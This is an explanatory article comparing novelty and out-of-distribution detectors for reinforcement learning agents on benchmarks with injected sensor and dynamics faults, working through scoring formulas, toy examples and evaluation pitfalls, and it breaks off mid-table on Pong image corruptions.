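# How novelty detectors for reinforcement learning agents compare on benchmarks with injected faults and shifts

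## What does a perturbation-injection test measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each time step, the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. Formally, the environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent's policy is the trained rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. One step of experience, $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, is called a transition, and a full run of these steps is called a trajectory.

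LunarLander, a small simulated game that recurs in this literature, is a useful example. The state consists of eight numbers, which give the landing craft's position, velocity, tilt and angular velocity, and whether each leg touches the ground. The agent can fire the left, main or right engine, or do nothing.

A policy that lands the craft well in training may fail once conditions change. Policies are often trained in simulation because real trials cost too much, and Danesh and Fern (2021) note in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* that a real environment also shifts after deployment through mechanical wear, weather or the behaviour of others. Conditions like those of training are in-distribution, and conditions unlike them are out-of-distribution (OOD). A detector is fitted on normal experience and gives each time step an anomaly score, with higher scores for stranger steps. To test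 a detector, researchers need to know exactly when OOD conditions begin, so they usually create those conditions themselves. They take a working agent, change something at a chosen step and check whether the score goes up. The deliberate change is an injected perturbation, and the step at which it begins is its onset.

### What the alarm is for

Haider and colleagues argued in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023) that a reliable agent should raise an alert whenever it meets a situation it has never seen and cannot handle. The response to an alert depends on the system. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues give the examples of an autonomous car that parks at the side of the road and a computer network that escalates a security warning.

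The agent can also ask for help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent stores each state in which it has consulted a mentor, along with the mentor's action. Before acting, it finds the nearest stored state with the same action as the one it plans to take. If that state is more than a fixed distance away, it hands the decision to the mentor. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which a novice agent decides at every step whether to act or yield control to an expert, and is penalized for each step the expert takes. They list novelty detection as one way to make that decision.

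An agent's uncertainty about which action to take is a poor guide to whether conditions are new, so letting it ask for help whenever it is unsure may not be an adequate substitute for a novelty detector. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes an experiment in which an agent trained on a game where the coin always lay at the far right wall. In the test, the coin lay in the middle of the level. Asking for help when uncertain improved the agent's results, but the agent asked most often at the far right wall and rarely at the coin, where the test differed from training.

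### One test from start to finish

For the test in *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a LunarLander policy for 210,000 steps, until it scored an average return of about 230, which counts as solving the game. They then froze the policy, so any later change in its behaviour came from the perturbation and not from more training.

The frozen policy next flew 30 clean runs of up to 500 steps. The researchers fitted eight detectors to these recordings, from simple distance measures to ensembles of neural networks, and set an alarm threshold for each, usually at a high percentile of its scores on normal flight. They then collected 20 runs for each of nine faults, with the fault always starting at step 166, a third of the way in. Every detector scored every step of every run. A label vector marked steps before the fault as 0 and steps from its onset to the end as 1. The detectors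 worked only from recordings, without access to the simulator.

Other groups vary the recipe. Danesh and Fern used 10,000 normal trajectories per environment and 1,000 anomalous ones for each type of fault, and drew the onset at random. So did Nasvytis and colleagues, who kept it at least five steps away from either end of the episode. In a later preprint by the same three researchers who wrote OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, split the clean runs into separate sets for fitting, for estimating how scores normally vary over an episode, for setting thresholds and for testing. The separation matters because a learned detector tends to score its own fitting data lower than fresh data, so a threshold taken from the fitting data would sit too low and fire too often. (This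 second preprint puts forward a detector of the researchers' own, which is worth remembering whenever its rankings come up.)

### Faults of sensing and faults of dynamics

A sensing fault, such as a noisy altimeter, a dead sensor or a delayed reading, changes what the agent observes but not the physics. A dynamics fault, such as stronger gravity or a weaker engine, changes the transition function itself. Nasvytis and colleagues call these sensory and semantic anomalies, respectively. The type of fault determines how researchers can inject it.

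Mittag and colleagues apply actuator and dynamics faults inside the running simulator, so the recorded states reflect both the fault and the policy's response to it. If they simulated a jammed main engine by changing every action after onset in a stored flight to "main engine", the data would show a lander that fires its engine constantly yet descends as gently as before. The log keeps the actions the policy commanded. The actions the lander actually executed are stored separately, where the detectors can't access them, much as an ordinary log wouldn't show that an actuator had broken.

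For sensing faults, they instead add noise to the stored recording after the policy has flown on clean readings, and only the detectors receive the noisy copy. The perturbed and clean runs therefore differ only in the fault. But this method omits the fault's effect on the agent's behavior. An agent with a noisy altimeter steers by the noisy readings, which changes its whole flight. Danesh and Fern kept that effect by corrupting the readings before they reached the policy. With recorded injection, the logged actions are also still responses to the clean readings, so a detector that considers states and actions together may pick up a mismatch that a live fault would not produce in the same form. "Sensor noise" is therefore not quite the same test in every benchmark.

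The nine faults in OOD-RL-Bench each have a severity $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 that sets their strength.

| Fault | Injection | Effect after onset |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian state noise | recording | adds noise to each reading, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ times that reading's own |
| State feature dropout | recording | sets each reading to zero with probability $0.8\sigma$ |
| Correlation break | recording | shuffles the values of a share $\sigma$ of the readings across time |
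| Regime switch | recording | shifts all readings by $2\sigma$ standard deviations and widens their spread |
| Observation delay | recording | replaces each state with one from up to 10 steps earlier |
| Stuck actuator | live | repeats a held engine action, more often as $\sigma$ rises |
| Dynamics scaling | live | multiplies each step's change of state by $1 + 1.5\sigma$ |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | live | applies the same scaling, but only when the policy commands the main engine |
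| Gradual drift | live | phases the same scaling in over 200 steps |

Severity has no common unit across perturbation types. At $\sigma = 0.8$, dynamics scaling makes each change of state 2.2 times its normal size, while observation delay makes observations arrive eight steps late, and the two are not necessarily equally hard to detect. The choice of severity can also bias a comparison, because a researcher who has seen the detectors' scores could choose the level at which a preferred detector does well.

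Researchers have chosen the strength of injected perturbations in several ways. Danesh and Fern ran pilot tests and avoided faults that make the agent crash soon after onset, because anyone can detect a crash and the aim is to raise the alarm before one. Nasvytis and colleagues graded noise by its effect on the agent's total reward, with light, medium and strong noise lowering it by about 1%, 25% and 50%. In the later preprint, Mittag and colleagues measured how much each fault altered the trajectories of a pilot policy before they ran any detector. They then defined five tiers, from roughly 20% to 100% of the largest effect that fault could reach. They excluded 15 of 54 pairings of environment and fault for reasons such as a higher setting producing a smaller effect. This procedure guards against favouritism but narrows the test, and the tiers still only rank strength within one fault in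 one environment.

### From scores to a result

The commonest summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. If $A$ is the set of anomalous steps, $N$ the set of normal steps and $z$ the score,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|A|\,|N|}\sum_{i \in A}\sum_{j \in N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[z_i > z_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[z_i = z_j]\Big),$$

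where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Nasvytis and colleagues object that it provides no rule for when to sound the alarm. For example, if every normal step scores 1, every anomalous step scores 2 and the threshold is 3, the AUROC is perfect but the alarm never sounds.

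The false-positive rate at 95% recall does involve a threshold. Take the highest threshold $h_{95}$ that still catches at least 95% of the anomalous steps, and count the share of normal steps that it flags as well:

$$\text{FPR}_{95} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N}\mathbf{1}[z_j \ge h_{95}].$$

The false positive rate at 95% detection is 0 for an ideal detector and about 0.95 for one that does no better than chance. Finding $h_{95}$, the threshold that flags 95% of anomalous scores, requires those scores, which nobody has before a real fault happens. The rate therefore measures how well the scores separate normal from anomalous data, not how a deployed alarm would behave.

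Detection delay comes closer to deployment. It uses a threshold $h$ set on clean data alone and counts the steps between the onset $t^*$ and the first alarm:

$$\text{delay} = \min\{t \ge t^* : z_t \ge h\} - t^*.$$

If the detector never raises an alarm, the delay is set to the largest value the episode allows, which is 334 steps in OOD-RL-Bench. A delay means little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would, on average, "detect" any fault within about 20 steps. The later preprint by Mittag and colleagues sets most thresholds at the 95th percentile of clean scores, which flags about 25 steps in a clean run of 500. Danesh and Fern reported false alarms on the order of 10% of normal steps for their own detectors and judged that far too high for practical use. False alarms cause unnecessary stops, and Mittag and colleagues point out that operators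 who see too many of them learn to disregard alerts.

### The matched-time comparison

All of these formulas need a set of normal steps, and the obvious choice is the steps before onset in the same run. Danesh and Fern labelled their runs this way, as did Nasvytis and colleagues. But the anomalous steps then always come later than the normal ones, so any score that rises with time will seem to detect the anomaly.

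A detector can get a perfect AUROC on a run with no anomaly if its score rises over time. Suppose the score is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 over a six-step run in which nothing goes wrong, and steps 3 to 6 are labelled "anomalous". Each of the four labelled scores is higher than both earlier ones, so all eight pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 1.0. Choosing the onset at random gives the same result, because the labelled steps still come last.

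Researchers found this problem earlier in time-series data. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) named it run-to-failure bias after finding that many anomalies in a widely used Yahoo collection are near the end of the series, where an algorithm that always flags the last point is very likely to be right. A later survey, *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024), proposed the broader name nominal-to-anomaly bias, since not every anomaly is a failure. It added that the bias may be partly built into the problem because systems tend to work before they break.

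The matched-time comparison takes its normal steps from a clean twin of each perturbed run, which has the same policy and random seed but no fault. The perturbed run's scores after onset are the anomalous set, and the twin's scores over the same time steps are the normal set. In the example, the twin also scores 3, 4, 5, 6 over those steps. Of the sixteen pairs, the perturbed score is higher in six, lower in six and tied in four. Counting each tie as half gives (6 + 2)/16 = 0.5, which is correct for a detector that did not detect the fault.

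OOD-RL-Bench reports a second check, the null baseline. The researchers put the false labels on clean runs, compute the null AUROC, and subtract its excess over 0.5 from the raw AUROC. In the example, the null AUROC is 1.0, so the raw AUROC of 1.0 again falls to 0.5.

Matching by time does not remove every effect of a climbing score, and the drift that inflated the within-run figure can lower the time-matched AUROC. OOD-RL-Bench's metric pools all the steps after onset, so it compares the perturbed score at step 3 with the twin's score at step 6 as well as at step 3. Suppose a real fault now adds half a point to every score, giving 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5 against the twin's 3, 4, 5 and 6. The perturbed score is higher at every step but in only ten of the sixteen pooled pairs, so the AUROC is 0.625.

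Once a live fault begins, the twin also matches the perturbed run only in timestep. A lander with a stuck engine soon flies somewhere its twin never goes, so a detector can score well by picking up on the unusual position without any information about the engine. Mittag and colleagues note that their own stuck-actuator test measures how visible the fault's consequences are and does not show that a detector has identified the cause.

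## How does each family of detector compute its score?

A detector's score depends only on the inputs to its formula, and these differ between detectors. Some use a single state, some use a state and the action, some compare a predicted next state with the real one, and some use a sequence of recent states.

The differences are easier to see in a toy problem where the state is one number, the agent's position, and the agent moves by pushing +1 or −1. On a clean step, the position changes by exactly the push. Over normal runs, the positions have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Suppose the agent is at 0 and pushes by +1, so a clean step ends at 1. If a fault doubles the actuator gain, the same push moves the agent to 2. If a fault instead adds an offset of +7 to the sensor, the agent still moves to 1, but the sensor reads 8.

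### Ensembles of dynamics models

A dynamics model is a network trained on normal transitions to predict the next state from the current state and action. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, by Haider and colleagues, introduced PEDM, a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model that uses five such networks. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on its own resample of the same normal data, drawn with replacement, so their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce.

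For every number in the state, network $b$ outputs a mean $\mu_b$ and a variance $\sigma_b^2$. Training minimizes

$$\frac{\log \sigma_b^2(s_t,a_t)}{2}+\frac{\big(s_{t+1}-\mu_b(s_t,a_t)\big)^2}{2\,\sigma_b^2(s_t,a_t)}.$$

A network can shrink the second term by outputting a large variance, but this increases the first term. The sum of the two terms is lowest when the variance matches the network's average squared error, so the variance comes to represent how random the environment is at that point.

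To score a transition, PEDM draws 200 samples from each network's predicted distribution, which gives 1,000 candidate next states. It measures the squared error of every candidate against the next state that actually followed, and keeps the smallest:

$$z_t=\min_{b\le 5,\;k\le 200}\big\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(b,k)}_{t+1}\big\rVert^2 .$$

In the toy problem, three models with one sample each might predict 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. On the clean step, one prediction is exactly right, so the score is 0. With the doubled gain, the agent lands at 2.0. The squared errors are 1.00, 0.81 and 1.21, and the score is the smallest of these, 0.81. The next push gives the same score because it moves the agent from 2 to 4 while the models predict values near 3.

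With the minimum, one correct prediction is enough for a transition to count as normal. If a push sometimes slips in normal operation and leaves the agent at 0, a few samples will land near 0, so the slip will score low. An average over all samples would give it a higher score. Haider and colleagues compared the minimum with the mean, median and maximum on a simulated robot arm with altered action strength. The minimum did best, and they report the same result in all their scenarios.

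The same rule also gives small faults low scores. In the toy problem, any outcome close to 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 scores near zero. Wide predictions do the same for larger faults. If a network predicts a mean of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 4 of its 200 samples will on average fall within 0.1 of 2.0, and the doubled gain will score near zero. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that with enough samples the minimum approaches zero even for anomalies. They did not see this with 200 samples per network, but that is a small number for tasks whose states contain up to 23 values, because a sample has to match the outcome in every value at once.

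PEDM raises an alarm when its score exceeds the largest score on held-out normal transitions, and Mittag and colleagues kept this rule in their benchmark. The maximum tends to grow with the number of held-out transitions. Haider and colleagues held out five episodes per task, and episodes of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, last 1,000 steps, compared with 150 to 200 in their other tasks. On HalfCheetah, the rule gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.60. Using the mean normal score as the threshold gave 0.83, but that threshold flags every normal step that scores above average.

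Ensemble disagreement uses the same kind of models and leaves out the comparison with reality. It measures how far the $M$ predictions lie from their own average $\bar s_{t+1}$:

$$z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\lVert \hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}-\bar s_{t+1}\big\rVert^2 .$$

The predictions 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 have mean 1.0 and squared deviations of 0, 0.01 and 0.01, so the score is about 0.007. The score is the same on the clean step and with the doubled gain, because the formula does not use the observed next state. In their later preprint, Mittag and colleagues use the standard deviation instead of the variance, but that score does not use the observed next state either. A practical advantage is that the score can be computed before the agent acts.

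The sensor offset reverses this pattern. On the step where it begins, the models still receive a reading of 0 and a push of +1, so disagreement stays at 0.007, while the smallest squared error jumps to $(8-1.1)^2$, or about 47.6. On the next push, the input is a reading of 8 and the new reading is 9. Suppose the models, now four standard deviations from the middle of their training data, predict 8.0, 9.0 and 10.0. Disagreement rises to 0.67, about a hundred times its clean value, but PEDM's score falls back to 0 because one of the three predictions matches the new reading.

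A constant offset can therefore make PEDM's score spike once and then return to normal. That spike would trigger an alarm with zero detection delay, but one high score among hundreds of ordinary ones barely changes the AUROC.

Haider and colleagues used the same networks to compare a variance score of this kind with their smallest-error score on perturbations such as added forces and altered body mass. The variance score had an AUROC of 0.49 on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and 0.74 on Pusher (a robot arm moving an object), while the smallest-error score had 0.96 and 0.85. They conjecture that the networks often make the same confident mistake on anomalous states. The formula offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap, because the variance should not change when the physics changes but the state and action are familiar.

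They also tried scoring a transition by its likelihood under the predicted distribution. This nearly matched the smallest-error score on CartPole, whose state has 5 numbers (0.95 against 0.96), but fell behind on HalfCheetah, whose state has 23 (0.84 against 0.93). They attribute this to even normal outcomes having very low likelihood in many dimensions, which lets tiny errors dominate the score. Mittag and colleagues nevertheless proposed a detector in 2026 that relies on transition likelihoods, with added calibration and smoothing.

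### Distances from normal data

The Mahalanobis distance needs no model of the dynamics. The detector computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of normal data and scores a new input $x_t$ by

$$z_t=(x_t-\mu)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x_t-\mu).$$

The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the matrix invertible when some readings duplicate others or hardly vary. For a single number, the formula reduces to the squared distance from the mean divided by the variance. The clean reading of 1 scores $1^2/2^2=0.25$. Doubling the gain brings the agent to 2, which scores 1, an ordinary value for normal data. The offset reading of 8 scores $8^2/2^2=16$, and the score stays near 16 as long as the readings stay near 8.

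With several readings, the Mahalanobis distance uses their covariance, so unusual combinations get higher scores. For example, if two readings each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the pair (2, 2) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 4. The pair (2, −2) has the same Euclidean distance from the mean, and each of its values is just as common, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 80 because the two readings normally rise and fall together.

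The choice of $x_t$ matters as much as the formula. Mittag and colleagues define the detector for states, state-action pairs or whole transitions, and in the later preprint they fit it to states. If it had been fitted to whole transitions, the detector would have caught the doubled gain. If slight noise gives $s_{t+1}-s_t-a_t$ a standard deviation of 0.1 around a mean of 0 on clean steps, a value of 1 adds $1/0.01=100$ to the squared distance. This works because a covariance matrix can capture the linear relation in the toy dynamics. It can't capture the nonlinear dynamics of a tumbling lander in the same way.

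A different choice is to measure distance inside a neural network. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked with Atari video games, where a state is an image. They pass each image through the agent's own policy network and take the output $f(s)$ of the layer just before the last, a list of numbers known as a feature vector. Then they group normal states by the action the policy chose, compute a mean and covariance for each group $c$, and score a new state by its distance to the nearest group:

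$$M(s)=\min_{c}\,\big(f(s)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top\hat\Sigma_c^{-1}\big(f(s)-\hat\mu_c\big).$$

The method first compresses the features to fewer dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions that vary most. It then fits one group per action, so as defined it needs an agent that chooses from a finite list of actions.

If the features in each group follow a Gaussian distribution, an alarm threshold can be calculated without any anomalous data. The squared distance from a state to its own group then follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features, so a threshold at the 95th percentile should pass 95% of normal states. With one feature the threshold is 3.84, which would pass the toy score of 1 and flag the score of 16. Zhang and colleagues also apply this distribution to the smallest squared distance to any group. That distance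 can't exceed the distance to the state's own group, so under their assumption the rule flags at most 5% of normal states. The threshold depends entirely on the features being Gaussian, which may not be true of real features.

They also propose a robust version for fitting data that already contain faults. Suppose 100 normal readings with mean 0 and variance 4 are mixed with 5 faulty readings of 8. The faulty readings pull the mean towards 8 and raise the variance to 6.7, so the squared distance of a reading of 8 drops from 16 to 8.7. The robust version searches for the subset of a chosen size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, in effect the most tightly packed subset, and computes the mean and covariance from that subset alone.

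Network features can also discard the information needed to detect a fault. A policy network learns to keep what helps it choose an action, and a position of 8 may require the same action as a position of 3. If the network's only feature is $\tanh(s)$, which levels off at 1 for large $s$, then the feature has a variance of about 0.64 for normally distributed positions with standard deviation 2. The offset reading of 8 gives a feature of almost exactly 1 and a squared distance of about 1.6, a tenth of its score on the raw reading.

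### An exploration bonus used as an alarm

Some games give rewards so rarely that an agent learns almost nothing from them. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) added a reward for reaching unfamiliar observations, which enabled their agent to get through much of the hard game Montezuma's Revenge. Their method, RND, produces a number that is high for unfamiliar inputs, which a detector can use as an anomaly score.

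RND needs two networks. The target network $f$ gets random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor network $\hat f$ trains on normal observations to reproduce the target's output. The score is the predictor's remaining error:

$$z_t=\big\lVert \hat f(s_t;\theta)-f(s_t)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs like those they trained on. To test whether prediction error measures novelty, Burda and colleagues trained predictors on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with a varying number of images of one other digit. The error on unseen images of that other digit fell as its share of the training images grew. The experiment also answers their own objection that a predictor could copy the target perfectly on all inputs, which would make every score zero. Ordinary training did not produce such a predictor.

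RND predicts the output of a frozen random network because that output contains no randomness and a predictor of the same design can represent it. A model that predicts the next observation has large errors wherever the environment is random, so an agent rewarded for those errors will sit in front of a television showing static. As a detector, RND shouldn't confuse ordinary randomness with novelty, a risk that any score based on next-state prediction error has to manage.

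Burda and colleagues also connect RND to ensembles. Under certain assumptions, each number in the output acts like one member of an ensemble trained to predict zero, and the squared error estimates the variance of that ensemble. RND is thus related to ensemble disagreement, except that it takes only the observation as input, not the action.

In the toy problem, the doubled gain takes the agent to 2, where training positions are common, so the score should stay low. The offset reading of 8 lies where the predictor had almost no training data, so the score should rise, by an amount that depends on the target's random weights. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) makes the related criticism that the RND bonus is an unnormalized distance in a learned space and does not correspond to a count of visits. RND therefore has no equivalent of the chi-squared threshold, and its alarm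 threshold has to be set from scores on clean data.

When RND is used for exploration, its predictor keeps training so that the bonus fades as a place becomes familiar. A detector that kept training would gradually learn a persistent fault, so its predictor has to stay frozen after fitting. Burda and colleagues convert each reading to standard deviations from its mean and clip the result to between −5 and 5, because the frozen target network can't adapt to the scale of its inputs. With this clipping, toy readings of 12 and 20 would get identical scores. An alarm that only has to detect extreme readings still works, but the score stops growing with the severity of the fault.

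### Simple statistical baselines

Kernel density estimation places a small bump $K$ on each of the $n$ normal data points and adds the bumps up to estimate how common each region is. With $d$ readings per state and a bump width $b$,

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{n\,b^{d}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{b}\right),\qquad z_t=-\log\big(\hat p(x_t)+\epsilon\big),$$

where the tiny constant $\epsilon$ avoids the logarithm of zero. If the toy positions follow a bell curve, many data points and narrow bumps give scores of about 1.7 for the clean reading of 1, 2.1 for the doubled gain and 9.6 for the offset reading, in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance.

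The Mahalanobis and kernel density detectors give conflicting results when normal data form clusters. Suppose the agent spends half its time near −2 and half near 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each value, and a dead sensor then reports 0. The Mahalanobis score is 0, the lowest possible, because 0 is the overall mean. The kernel score is 8.2, compared with 0.9 at the centre of a cluster, because the density at 0 is very low. Kernel density works less well when each state has many readings, because the data points lie far apart and the estimate depends heavily on the bump width.

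The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations over time. It follows one quantity $e_t$ with a normal mean $\nu$:

$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k),\qquad z_t=g_t .$$

The slack $k$ is subtracted at each step so that ordinary fluctuations don't accumulate. Let $e_t$ be the toy reading in standard deviations from its mean, and let $k=0.5$. A reading near 2 is only one standard deviation high and would never look odd by itself, but if the readings stay there, the sum grows by 0.5 per step and reaches 10 after twenty steps. Readings near 8 add 3.5 per step. If the agent with the doubled gain alternates between 0 and 2, however, each step at 0 subtracts the 0.5 that the step at 2 added, so the sum never exceeds 0.5.

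CUSUM can follow any quantity. If it followed the prediction error of a dynamics model, it would accumulate evidence of the doubled gain on every push. In their later preprint, Mittag and colleagues instead ran it on the readings themselves. Their version adds up deviations in both directions, lets old evidence decay, and reports the largest total over all readings. The sum also grows on normal runs, because a lander's height starts above its average for the flight and ends below it, and so spends long stretches on one side of the mean.

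A rolling-window detector summarizes the last $L$ steps with statistics such as each reading's mean, its spread and the size of its changes from step to step. It then compares these statistics with those from normal runs, for instance by computing a distance. Two published detectors, DEXTER and DEEDEE, also start from statistics over time.

Such statistics can reveal the doubled gain without any record of the action. Suppose the toy readings are slightly noisy, so that on clean runs the average size of a change over four steps has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. One step after the gain doubles, the window holds changes of 1, 1, 1 and 2. Their average, 1.25, is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. After four steps the average is 2, which is 10 standard deviations above it. Averaging dilutes the first faulty step, but the signal becomes much clearer within a few steps.

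This depends on every push having the same size. If the agent could push by 1 or by 2, a change of 2 would be ordinary, and a detector could flag it only by using the agent's chosen push as an input.

### Which faults should raise which score?

The table lists the predictions that the formulas imply for the faults in OOD-RL-Bench. "Every step" means that the score should be high throughout the fault, "some steps" that it should be high at some steps during the fault, and "indirect" that it should rise only once the fault has carried the agent into unfamiliar states. "Little" means that the score should stay near its clean level. The column for single-state scores covers Mahalanobis distance on raw states, kernel density and RND, while CUSUM and the window statistics work on readings.

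| Fault | PEDM | Ensemble disagreement | Single-state scores | CUSUM | Window statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, dropout, shuffled readings | every step | some steps | some steps | little | every step |
| Constant offset (toy example) | onset, then little | every step after onset | every step | every step | every step |
| Regime switch | every step | every step | every step | every step | every step |
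| Observation delay | some steps | little | little | little | onset only |
| Stuck actuator | some steps | indirect | indirect | indirect | some steps |
| Dynamics scaling | every step | indirect | indirect | indirect | every step |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | some steps | indirect | indirect | indirect | some steps |
| Gradual drift | later steps | indirect | indirect | indirect | later steps |

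Noise should be easy for PEDM and window statistics to detect because it disturbs the change from one step to the next. In the toy problem, noise with a standard deviation of 1.6 increases the spread of a single reading only from 2 to about 2.6, but it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2.3 to the difference between successive readings, which is normally exactly 1 in size. Noise averages out to zero, so CUSUM accumulates little. For PEDM, the regime switch differs from a constant offset because it widens the spread of the readings as well as shifting them, and the wider spread makes the steps between readings larger.

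Each delayed reading is normal on its own, and the series is normal too except for a jump when the delay begins, so detecting the delay requires the recorded actions. If the readings lag by one step, and the agent pushed +1 last time and pushes −1 now, the model predicts a move from 0 to about −1. The log instead shows the earlier move to 1, and the smallest squared error is 3.61. When the two pushes are the same, the error is zero. Similarly, a stuck actuator produces a large error only when the logged command differs from the push that the engine repeats.

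The fault directly affects the dynamics only when the main engine fires, which limits the AUROC any score can get from that effect alone. If the engine fires on 30% of the steps after onset, a detector that ranks those steps above every clean step and does no better than chance on the rest has an AUROC of $0.3\times1+0.7\times0.5=0.65$. A detector can do better only if the fault also leaves traces on the steps when the engine isn't firing.

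Gradual drift at a severity of 0.8 multiplies each step's change by a factor that grows to 1.06 after ten steps and 1.6 after a hundred. After ten steps, a toy push ends at 1.06, which is within the spread of the clean predictions, and PEDM gives it a score of 0.0016. After a hundred steps, the score is 0.25.

In the same preprint as their results, Mittag and colleagues wrote that they expected Mahalanobis distance and kernel density to do best when readings move away from the normal range, and CUSUM to do best on sustained shifts. Both expectations fit the formulas. But they also grouped ensemble disagreement with PEDM as detectors that respond to altered dynamics. By its formula, disagreement can respond only to an unfamiliar state or action, so a high score under dynamics scaling would reflect the unfamiliar states that the altered physics had led the lander into.

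## How did ensembles fare in the comparisons of 2019 to 2025?

Ensembles won most of the comparisons published between 2019 and 2025, before the two preprints by Mittag and colleagues. These papers use "ensemble" for two kinds of detector. In one kind, the networks estimate how much reward the agent will collect, and the score is high when their estimates disagree. In the other, the networks model the environment, and the score is high when the next state doesn't fit what they learned. Four of the five groups had proposed the detector that won their test.

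### Ensembles of value estimates

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked with agents that learn by Q-learning. The agent's network estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action, which is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking it. Like ensemble disagreement, the score measures the spread of several estimates, here $K$ estimates of the chosen action's value:

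$$z_t=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(Q_k(s_t,a_t)-\bar Q(s_t,a_t)\big)^2 .$$

They obtained the estimates with a bootstrap network and with dropout. The bootstrap network has ten output layers, called heads, on top of shared layers, and each head learns from its own random sample of about a fifth of the experience. Dropout runs a single network ten times, switching off a random 5% of its units each time. They also tried a bootstrap network that adds the output of a fixed random network to each head's output, and a form of dropout that learns what share of units to switch off.

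The agent had to cross a small grid from the left half to a goal in the right half. For the test, the researchers swapped the two halves for whole episodes, so there was no onset within an episode. At each stage of training, they averaged uncertainty over 30 test episodes. The bootstrap networks' uncertainty fell as the agent learned and was always higher in the swapped grid, and adding a random network widened the gap. With dropout, uncertainty sometimes rose during training, and at some stages it was higher in the familiar grid than in the swapped one. The 30 episodes differed in their start and goal positions, so they don't show how much the result would change with another trained agent.

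In a follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) turned the score into an alarm called UBOOD. It flags any step whose uncertainty exceeds the mean on training data by more than one standard deviation, which would include about 16% of normal steps if the uncertainties were normally distributed. The group shifted the start and goal of the grid task one column at a time and moved the landing pad in LunarLander in similar stages. On the grid, the bootstrap versions had F1 scores from 0.67 for the mildest shift to 0.96 for the fifth. On LunarLander, the best score was 0.90, again on the strongest shift. Dropout scored between 0.02 and 0.74 on the grid and between 0.28 and 0.48 on LunarLander, with no visible relation to the size of the shift.

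The F1 score of 0.67 is weak, because an alarm that sounds at every step also scores 0.67 when half the steps are anomalous. The labelling is part of the problem, since every step after a shift of one column counts as anomalous, even though about 64% of the combinations of start and goal columns also occur in training. The LunarLander test is easier in another respect, because the researchers added the pad's coordinates to the state, and an unfamiliar pad position is therefore part of the agent's input from the first step. A value ensemble receives no such signal of a physics fault as long as the states stay familiar.

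Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared dropout, an ensemble of separately trained networks, and DropConnect, which switches off connections between units instead of whole units. They proposed no detector of their own. They changed gravity, masses, lengths and forces by factors of up to 10 on CartPole and up to 20 on Pendulum (swinging up a pole with a motor). On the video game Pong, they corrupted the images with noise, blur or pixelation. They kept the altered versions in which the trained agent failed, and ran five trials of each test.

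They concluded that ensembles detect best and vary least from trial to trial, but their main tables give the best of the five trials. On CartPole the best trial had an AUROC of 0.993 for the ensemble, 0.992 for DropConnect and 0.780 for dropout. They list both leading methods for only one altered CartPole, which has a pole four times the normal length. There the two effectively tied, with five-trial averages of 0.883 (standard deviation 0.064) for the ensemble and 0.880 (standard deviation 0.089) for DropConnect.

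On Pendulum the ensemble came last. Its best average was 0.60, against 0.64 for DropConnect and 0.68 for dropout. Even this ranking is loose, because the ensemble's figures are for a shorter or lighter pole, and the other methods' figures are for stronger gravity or a longer or heavier pole. On Pong, where they reported only DropConnect and the ensemble, both methods faced the same corruptions:

| Corruption of the Pong images | DropConnect | Ensemble |
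|---|---|---|
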